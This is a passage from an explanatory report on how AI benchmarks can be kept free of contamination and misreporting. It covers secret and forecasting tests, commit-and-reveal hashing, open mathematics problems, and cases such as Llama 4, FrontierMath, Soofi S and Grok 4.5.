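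Funding from AI companies is another possible concern. First Proof received unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and used some of the money to pay for writing problems and assessing solutions. The referees got modest research funding. A donor would have difficulty buying a better grade, because the referees didn't know which system had written which solution, and First Proof publishes the solutions, reports and logs. Donor influence on the choice of problems or the rules for entry is harder to rule out.

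### The third batch

The third batch used proofs of up to 12 pages and again had 30 referees. All testing took place from 2 to 5 October, and First Proof (2026) published the results on 14 October. Each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

The organisers also introduced negative marks, so that giving no answer was better than giving a wrong one. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Anthropic's Siege submitted nothing for five problems and got three of the other five right. The number of correct solutions is therefore a poor measure of how many problems a cautious system could have solved if it had always guessed.

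Ten problems are enough to distinguish very different systems but not similar ones. If ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra were equally good, a difference of 9 to 7 or larger would occur at least half the time. But equally good systems would produce a split as uneven as ProofCouncil's 9 to 0 lead over Humanize only about one time in 250. The rise in scores since June is encouraging for AI developers but doesn't measure progress precisely, because the problems were different.

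Humanize ran on Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Das had reported as getting a perfect score at the Olympiad three months earlier. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes the model as "self-served", meaning that the team ran the weights itself. Moonshot had published the weights in the summer, so there was little need to rely on anyone's word about training dates. The contrast between 42 out of 42 and 0 out of 10 shows how little a perfect score on one kind of mathematics may reveal about another. It doesn't show that Kimi K3 had seen the Olympiad problems, because research problems differ from competition problems, and the harness and the grading were different too.

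Web search remained an issue. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean all had it switched on.

The same paper tests another system on the third batch after the batch was published, using a language model to compare the results with the published answers. The paper notes that these grades are not reviews of the proofs. A later run like this lacks the secrecy and expert grading of the original test, so its score is not directly comparable. First Proof plans to test new problems in January 2027.

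### Committing to a question before showing it

Participants in a test with secret questions also have to trust the test maker, who could replace a hard question after seeing who had entered or quietly change an answer after seeing the solutions. **Commit-and-reveal** prevents this with the same kind of hash that can identify a model's weights.

Suppose a question asks for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 6, and the answer is 1. Before the test, the test maker could publish the SHA-256 hash of the character "1", which begins 6b86b273. After the test she reveals the answer, and anyone can hash it to confirm that she hasn't changed it.

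This hash also gives the answer away, because an entrant can hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until a result matches. A couple of cryptographers made the same mistake in late 2026, when they posted the hash of an unreleased Anthropic paper's title. Gagliardoni (2026), in *The Anthropic "Breakthrough" Cryptanalytic Nothingburger*, recounts that others found the title within minutes by trying likely ones.

The remedy is to add a long random string, called a salt:

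1. The test maker puts all the questions, answers and grading rules in one file and adds a random salt of 128 bits.
2. She publishes the file's hash somewhere that she can't alter later.
3. The models take the test, and she records their answers.
4. She publishes the file, including the salt.
5. Anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the published hash.

A guesser now needs the salt as well as the answer, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible salts, far too many to try. Putting everything in one file prevents a test maker from committing to many answers separately and later revealing only the convenient ones. Encrypted answers served a similar purpose in First Proof's first batch, where the organisers published them with the questions and unlocked them a week later.

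The hash shows that the file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the questions are new, because a test maker can hash a 2019 problem today. It also doesn't show that she kept the questions secret or that her answers are right. The hash protects participants from a test maker who changes the file later, but it gives a reader no reason to believe that the model hadn't seen the test.

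A temporal holdout needs evidence that the questions did not exist before a certain date. The K Prize had this evidence because its tasks came from dated reports by GitHub users. A test maker who writes her own questions can get some of the same assurance by including something nobody could have predicted, such as figures from that morning's news, but only if the solution depends on it.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

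Many test makers keep a benchmark private for years instead of publishing it after one use. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this helps prevent saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. Of the 60 text benchmarks studied, 29 had high or very high saturation, and the study found no meaningful difference between public and private ones.

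Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

and s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error, SE. For a benchmark with n questions, they calculate

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

The usual formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. This makes the scores look much less certain. For a benchmark with 900 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.77, which counts as high saturation. Dividing by n would lower it to less than 0.001, which counts as very low. The two formulas rank benchmarks similarly, but they place only 18.3% of them in the same category out of the study's five.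 The figure of 29 saturated benchmarks therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula.

A more basic problem with the comparison of public and private benchmarks is that only 4 of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of private benchmarks that saturate would run from about 7% to 93%. The study therefore provides no evidence that private benchmarks last longer, but its sample is too small to establish that they saturate as fast as public ones.

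Keeping questions secret can make scores more believable, but it doesn't make the questions harder, so a private benchmark can still saturate without contamination if models become good at the task. The scores are then genuine but no longer help anyone choose between models. Scores on a public benchmark may stay far apart only because some models have memorised more of it than others.

Akhtar and colleagues advise test makers not to rely on secrecy alone in the long term, since developers can still train on similar questions. They also recommend larger benchmarks and regular updates, including hidden subsets that change over time. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but partly because the saturation index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

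Test makers with expensive questions have to choose between these aims. First Proof writes new problems for every batch, which limits what developers can learn from earlier rounds, but it needs 30 expert referees to grade ten problems. Keeping the same questions for several years is much cheaper and lets testers compare old and new models on the same test, but the questions become less secret each time they are sent through an API.

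## Forecasts and open problems, where no answer exists yet

Forecasting is the strictest kind of temporal holdout because the correct answer doesn't exist when the model responds. A model asked for next month's inflation rate can't have been trained on the answer or look it up, so it doesn't matter when its training data ended, whether it is behind an API, or whether it can search the web. A sealed question is a weaker test because somebody already knows the answer and must keep it secret.

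Open problems in mathematics are almost as safe from leaks as forecasts. A conjecture is already true or false, but if nobody has proved or refuted it, the training data can't contain a proof. It is hard, however, to be sure that nobody has already settled it.

### How ForecastBench works

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, describe a live forecasting benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute still runs:

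1. Every night, a program collects new questions. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and others from regularly updated data, such as the number of protests in each country.
2. Every two weeks, the program draws a question set from this collection. The sets originally had 1,000 questions and now have 500, half from each kind of source.
3. AI teams get the set 24 hours before a deadline and submit a probability for each question. The short notice makes it impractical for people to answer by hand.
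4. The organisers keep the forecasts and wait. Data questions come due after fixed periods that range from 7 days to 10 years, and market questions when the event is decided.
5. A program scores the forecasts as the outcomes arrive.

The score is the Brier loss described earlier, (p − y)², so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% within 30 days. Reporting 70% gives a score of 0.09 if they do and 0.49 if they don't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead would raise the expected score to 0.30, so exaggerating makes the score worse on average.

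The leaderboard converts average scores to the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

### Current results against human forecasters

In 2024, 39 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, answered 200 ForecastBench questions. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, about the same as the general public.

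AI systems have since caught up, or nearly caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system searches for news and combines forecasts from several models.

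A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, and this comparison is rather indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* notes that the newest models and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores are a snapshot from 2024. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and has announced a new human round for autumn 2026.

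For each market question, the forecasters also had the market's price from ten days before the deadline, which is in effect a forecast by other people. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much this price helped on market questions that had been decided by August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
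| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The institute's test models would have done better by copying the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better. Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction for these two because other people had singled them out in advance. That argument is weaker for Cassi than for the superforecasters, because the institute singled out Cassi for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

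A live test rules out memory of the outcome, but it doesn't show that a model made its forecast independently, because the model can read the market price in its instructions or find it online. One remedy is to give every forecaster the price and measure only how much each one improves on it, as the table allows.

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which people and AI systems answer the same live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best people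 on ordinary questions, though the Metaculus result is better evidence that they equal the best people than that they beat them.

### Why backtests are weaker

A live test takes weeks or longer, so researchers often use backtests. They let the system search the web but restrict the results to pages from before the supposed forecast date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found several ways outcomes can still leak to the system.

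The dates on web pages are unreliable. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo" and limited the results to January to September 2024, one result was dated January but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. A filter can remove pages like this, but today's search engine also uses later information to rank old pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Even if every page in such a list were old, the selection would still hint at the future. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simpler search methods or ones built before the forecast date, though these may find much less.

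The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 takes an old question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", and keeps it because the answer is now known. A "yes" could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and 10% in another had this flaw.

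Some test makers write questions from later news stories, which creates a similar problem. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself is a clue to the answer. In that data set, even simple classifiers used such clues to get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

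Even after training ends, a model can receive newer information through its system prompt, the instructions a developer adds to every conversation. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, though the model's knowledge ended in November 2024. An evaluator who relies on a release date therefore has to check the system prompt too.

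None of this proves that a particular backtest is wrong. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on two old ForecastBench rounds, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of the search results. Even that share could matter, because a single page that states the outcome can turn a poor forecast into a nearly perfect one. The system's live test covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish it from the market consensus. ForecastBench's questions stop protecting against leakage once their outcomes are public, which is why Zhang and Stadie could use them to study it.

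### The cost of waiting

ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds a new system to its main leaderboard. A preliminary ranking, based only on data questions, takes about ten days. Longer-range forecasts take much longer to score. Only 57 of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024 had resolved two years later.

A developer may replace a model before its forecasts can be scored. First Proof tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at the start of June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra at the start of October. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had made a 180-day forecast during the June test, it could not have been scored until late November. The score would still be useful for studying progress, but it would come too late for a customer choosing between models in the summer.

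Forecasting questions are also less independent than mathematics problems. One election or war can decide dozens of them. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then N questions give about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 500 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 19. The real correlations vary from pair to pair, but this shows why a large question set may give a much less precise result than its size suggests.

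Correlated questions also reward gambling. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election that is a coin toss. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty gets 0 if right and 1 if wrong, for an average of 0.5. The gambler is the worse forecaster but beats the honest one half the time. With hundreds of entries, some of the leaders are likely to be lucky gamblers, even if none of them meant to gamble. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, which means waiting longer for results.

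### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

Tests on open problems can be much faster, since a proof can be checked as soon as the model has written it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Each solves or makes substantial progress on an open problem, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

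This release is more informative than a list of successes because it includes the number of problems attempted. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made some progress on about 9% of them. A company that publishes ten solutions may have tried 12 problems or 4,000, and a mathematician with a new problem would have very different expectations in the two cases. OpenAI's previous release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success.

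The number of attempts at each problem matters too. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI estimates each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, so these results did not depend on enormous numbers of retries.

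Even so, 9% is not a general success rate, because it depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Open problems range from famous conjectures to questions that a few people have thought about briefly. The 9% also counts partial progress as success.

The research group Epoch AI has a benchmark that fixes the problems and the number of attempts in advance. Its *FrontierMath* describes a collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and for which a program can check a proposed solution. The collection had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four runs per problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run, and a mathematician confirms any solution that the program accepts.

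Checking programs can also reject correct work. Epoch AI (2026) removed two problems because their checkers were not reliable enough at recognising correct solutions.

### What proof checking adds

About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author writes each definition and step of the proof as code, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the previous ones. Anyone can rerun the check, so a reader doesn't have to trust OpenAI or find an expert to read hundreds of papers.

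OpenAI warned that results without such a proof might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three papers because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Lean is very good at catching this kind of mistake.

A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. For instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's whole numbers, because they don't include negative numbers. A careless translation of a conjecture that involves subtraction could therefore be much easier to prove than the original, and a correct proof of it would settle a different question.

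Lean also doesn't check whether a proof was copied, so it replaces the grader but provides no evidence that the model hadn't seen the answer.

### Answers that already existed

"Open" often means only that the person who made the list doesn't know of a solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left behind about a thousand of them. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because someone found or checked the old proof.

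This caused an embarrassment in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that this misrepresented what had happened. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which Bloom had listed as open because he didn't know about the papers. Weil deleted the post. The literature search was useful, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 could solve open problems.

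A case from January 2026 is harder to classify. GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof of problem 281 on Bloom's list, and Terence Tao checked it. A reader of the site then noticed that the result follows quickly from two theorems published decades earlier. The model's proof took a different route, which makes copying less likely, but the problem was evidently easier than its open status suggested.

Long lists of problems make such cases more likely. Suppose 80 of 4,000 supposedly open problems, or 2%, had forgotten solutions. If a model solved all 80 by recalling or looking up the old proofs, they would make up more than a fifth of its 372 successes. The true share could be much lower, particularly if specialists chose the problems, but nobody can measure it without searching the literature for each problem.

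Good citations help readers trace where a proof came from, but models are still poor at providing them. In First Proof's October test, referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

Unpublished work is harder to rule out than obscure papers because nobody can search for it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

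In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested.

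Anthropic replied in The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If both statements are true, the Copenhagen conversations could not have reached the model through training or through the biologists who worked on the project.

Those statements don't address Mestre's preferred explanation, since a biologist could steer the agents towards a promising kind of enzyme without having seen the Copenhagen work. Two groups searching for relatives of CRISPR could also find the same system independently. So similar findings alone don't show that anything leaked.

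Two records would help settle the matter. A complete log of the search, including every human instruction, would show how much people guided it. The dates of the Copenhagen conversations could help because anything the team shared after Anthropic froze the model can't have affected its weights. Without these records, outsiders have only Anthropic's attestation to weigh against Mestre's suspicion. Researchers who want to use their unpublished results as a test should keep them out of AI chats, or at least insist on zero data retention, as First Proof's contributors did.

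### Which abilities can be tested this way

This kind of test needs a question that nobody has answered and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer later. Forecasts and many proofs meet both conditions. The search for a faster algorithm does too, because anyone can run the result and time it. In biology, an experiment can confirm what a newly found enzyme does, though this may take months.

Most of the work people give to AI models can't be tested with forecasts or open problems. Filling in a tax return or fixing a common software fault has a known solution, and success on an unsolved conjecture is weak evidence that a model can do either. There is also no agreed way to judge whether an essay is good.

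Open problems are a poor way to compare weaker models, since they would all score zero. A strong model's failure is also hard to interpret, because the problem may be too hard for anyone or have no solution of the kind requested.

An average Brier score can hide important differences between forecasters. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses at the coin tosses scores about 0.125. Another, who has no special knowledge of the rare events but is moderately good at the coin tosses, gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. Someone who needs warning of rare disasters would still want the first forecaster.

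Conditional forecasts are harder still, and Alexander lists them among the unsettled questions. One of his examples is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats win, we will find out whether the market crashes, but not whether it would have crashed if they had lost.

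## Which designs hold up when a developer wants to mislead

Most of the problems described so far could happen to a developer acting in good faith. But a developer that publishes its own scores benefits from high ones and controls most of the evidence that could prove them wrong.

### When misreporting pays

High scores help developers sell their models. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model. Investors look at these scores too. Test makers can also have a stake in the results. Bansal and Maini's *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2024) warned about conflicts of interest at private evaluators such as Scale AI, which also sells training data to developers.

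Misreporting pays when

G > p × F,

where G is the gain from the higher score, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty. If a few extra points bring in $20 million of sales and exposure would cost $200 million, misreporting pays whenever the chance of detection is below 10%.

This assumes that the method never flags an honest developer. If it flags one with probability f, an honest developer expects to lose fF, while a dishonest one expects G − pF, so a developer gains by misreporting when G > (p − f)F. A method that catches 60% of cheats but also flags 40% of honest developers deters only as much as one that catches 20% of cheats and flags no honest developers. The pooled statistical tests of finished models were right only 60% of the time, so they probably deter very little.

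Incentives can also differ within a company. A manager whose launch depends on the score may get most of the gain, while the company bears most of the penalty. Even a scrupulous developer has a reason not to look very hard for contamination, because the penalty for an accident is usually much smaller than for a lie. A thorough search also costs money and can only lower the published score.

That makes intent hard to judge from outside. In the cases below, negligence means failing to make a reasonable check, and deceit means knowingly giving readers a false impression. A developer can disclose either one afterward, and it matters a lot whether people have already relied on the score by then.

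### Llama 4: a different model from the one released

In April 2025, Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score was enough for second place, but it came from an "experimental chat version", as Meta's announcement noted. The version people could download ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it.

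LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants, and denied training on test sets. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun hadn't run the Llama team and had left to start his own company, but he was better placed than most to know.

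This case comes closest to deceit of those discussed here. Meta's wording was accurate, but a reader who saw the score next to the name of a downloadable model would naturally have assumed the score was for that model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), added that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. The site let developers test unreleased models and publish only the results they liked. LMArena objected that a developer who submits more variants than a rival isn't getting unfair treatment. (Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta.)

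Picking the best of many variants raises a developer's score even if the variants are all equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. The site can remove this luck by collecting fresh votes after the developer has made its choice, but that doesn't help if the developer then releases a different model.

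### FrontierMath: a sponsor with the answers

FrontierMath's main collection is a private set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, kept by Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI earlier. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

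There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. Both organisations share the blame for the failure to disclose. Still, a verbal promise about private data is extremely hard to check.

Under the terms Epoch published in 2025, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch also held back the solutions to 20 problems in Tier 4, a harder set it added later. A much higher score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has would be suspicious. But with scores near 50%, the margin of error for a comparison between 250 problems and 50 is about 15 percentage points, so a modest advantage would go unnoticed.

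When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power and an earlier version of the problem set for its own test, and it had changed the model before release, so Epoch's result doesn't show that OpenAI invented the earlier score. For customers, the effect was much the same as with Llama 4, because nobody could buy the system that had achieved that score.

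### Soofi S: test questions labelled as training data

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In July 2026, outsiders found rephrased GPQA questions, in English and machine-translated German, in an openly published training set called QA-base. A German consortium had used QA-base to train the language model Soofi S.

The consortium confirmed the finding and explained it in detail in a revised technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, QA-base was supposed to contain rephrased questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but its makers published all the questions in one file, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The consortium's program selected files by label, so it included the whole test. The team accepts that it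 was responsible for checking the label.

The team routinely watched for sudden jumps in scores during training and saw nothing wrong. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the test, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. HumanEval rose by 18.3 points over the same period. Droste and colleagues conclude that diluted, rephrased questions can produce a slow rise that looks just like real improvement. Some of the 11-point gain on GPQA-Diamond was probably real, but nobody can say how much.

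The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for every model in its comparison. It also withdrew a set of "held-out" benchmarks that had included GPQA. A wider check found the same mistake had affected three other tests, none of which the report had used. The team now checks each source against an approved list, which should prevent a repeat. It also searches its training data for phrases shared with its tests, but this search would probably have missed many of the rephrased questions.

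This was negligence followed by good disclosure. Outsiders could catch this kind of error only because the consortium published the data. A closed developer with the same bug would have published the same gradual improvement and quite possibly never have known about the bug.

### Grok 4.5: the company's own code

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. It also runs CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as an internal test for coding agents with tasks taken from real sessions in Cursor's editor. Cursor wrote in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the model has an advantage on CursorBench because its training had "accidentally" included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. Cursor doesn't know how large the advantage is. It left CursorBench out of the launch post's results, removed the code from the data for future models, and said it was working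 on a larger update to the test.

A buyer could still miss the warning, because Cursor's product page for the same model, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, lists CursorBench in the caption of its results chart without repeating the footnote. The training data may also overlap with the test beyond the leaked code. Cursor trained the model on trillions of tokens of data about how people use its editor, and CursorBench's tasks come from use of the same editor. The company doesn't explain how it kept the test sessions out of that data.

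Cursor's account is consistent with an accident, and Cursor volunteered the information, which outsiders could not have found in a closed data set. But a developer can also disclose a problem in a footnote and keep most of the benefit of a high score. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5, which reports a SWE-bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorisation, and to a similar note in Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 4.7. Readers who see the score in a sales presentation are unlikely to see the note.

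All four of these cases came to light through disclosure rather than a statistical test. Meta published weights, the Soofi consortium published data, and Epoch and Cursor published the awkward facts themselves. Because the known cases come mostly from people who were open about something, they are a poor guide to how common misreporting is. A heavy penalty for admitting a mistake would make them an even worse guide, since it would fall on the developers who let others look.

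### The same tricks against every design

A developer that wants to mislead can state a false cutoff, or fine-tune the model on test questions after the stated date, with or without rephrasing them first. It can try many private variants of the model and choose the best, or keep questions that evaluators send through its API. It can also substitute another system for the model, get people to help, or publish only the good results.

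| Design | What the developer could still do | Why its other options fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions newer than the stated cutoff, run by the test makers through an API | Lie about the date, train on the questions or rephrasings of them, serve a special version | The test makers choose the number of runs and publish the bad results too |
| Memory probes and before-and-after comparisons | Rephrase the questions, train the model not to recite them, lie about the date, serve a special version | These methods mainly catch careless copying |
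| Private questions that evaluators reuse through an API | Keep the questions and train the next model on them, serve a special version | The first use is safe from training, whatever the cutoff |
| Secret questions, with the developer running its own model | Try many variants, use human help or another system, hide a failure | Nobody can train on the questions before the test |
| Secret questions that outsiders send through an API once | Serve another system, or have people help behind the API | The questions have no second use, and outsiders fix the number of attempts |
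| Live forecasts from a developer's own system | Enter many variants, let people adjust the forecasts, advertise only the best | There is no answer to train on, whatever the cutoff |
| Open problems with computer-checked proofs | Use human help, try many systems, hide the failures | There is no known proof to copy, and a false one fails the check |
| Frozen weights in outsiders' hands, with later questions | Train for the format of the test, sell customers a different version | Outsiders control the questions, the model and the computer |

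The last row is the only one where the evaluator doesn't have to trust the developer about anything that affects the score. It covers the K Prize and a test that someone runs at home on downloaded weights, but it excludes the strongest models, which are closed. The K Prize still involves selection, since the best of 616 entries was probably a little lucky as well as good.

For closed models, secret questions that outsiders use only once look like the best available design. The main remaining risk is substitution, because the developer may recognise the evaluator's account and treat it differently. First Proof's 24-hour runs would have left time for an expert to step in, though there is no public sign that this happened.

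A trick is more likely to be detected when more people have to know about it. One employee can put a wrong date on a web page and later call it an editing mistake. Secretly helping a model with research mathematics takes a plan, access to the servers and several experts, and anyone involved could reveal it.

### Rephrasing, retention and selection

Holding back part of a benchmark may not help as much as it seems to. Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on reworded benchmark questions also improved scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark. Hubble's contaminated models gained almost nothing on unplanted questions, but their planted questions were mixed into a vast amount of other text during pretraining. A developer who fine-tunes on half of a test could therefore raise its model's score on the secret half too. The model would have learned something real, but it may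 be of little use outside that test.

Retained questions are useful to a developer even without answers, because it can hire people to solve them. Singh, Nan and colleagues showed how much such material can help by fine-tuning a model on different mixtures of data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from LMArena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no LMArena data to 49.9% when LMArena data made up 70% of the mixture.

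To check for retention, a test maker can split her secret questions at random, send one half through the API this year, and send both halves to the new model next year. If the developer trained on the questions it received, the new model should do better on the half sent first. Because the split is random, the halves differ in difficulty only by chance. With 100 questions in each half and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. Any gain that spreads to the other half also makes the difference smaller.

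A developer can mislead without making a false statement by publishing only selected results. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival on average, but its lead on any one benchmark varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the best eight, the model will appear to lead by about 4.6 points. The developer can prevent this by naming the tests, the model version and the number of attempts beforehand, and then publishing all the results.

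Internal benchmarks make selection even easier. In its launch post for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The post gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't explain how OpenAI had checked the tasks. Ganhotra wants every published score, including those on internal benchmarks, to come with an audit trail that covers leakage checks, hidden requirements in the tests and results on any cleaner subset. An audit trail written by the developer is still an attestation, but its claims are more specific and therefore easier to disprove.

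### Evaluators inside the companies

People with access to a developer's systems could check much of what outsiders have to take on trust. They could search the post-training data for test questions, read the real end date of each data set, count the variants the developer tried, and compare the tested model with the one customers get. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

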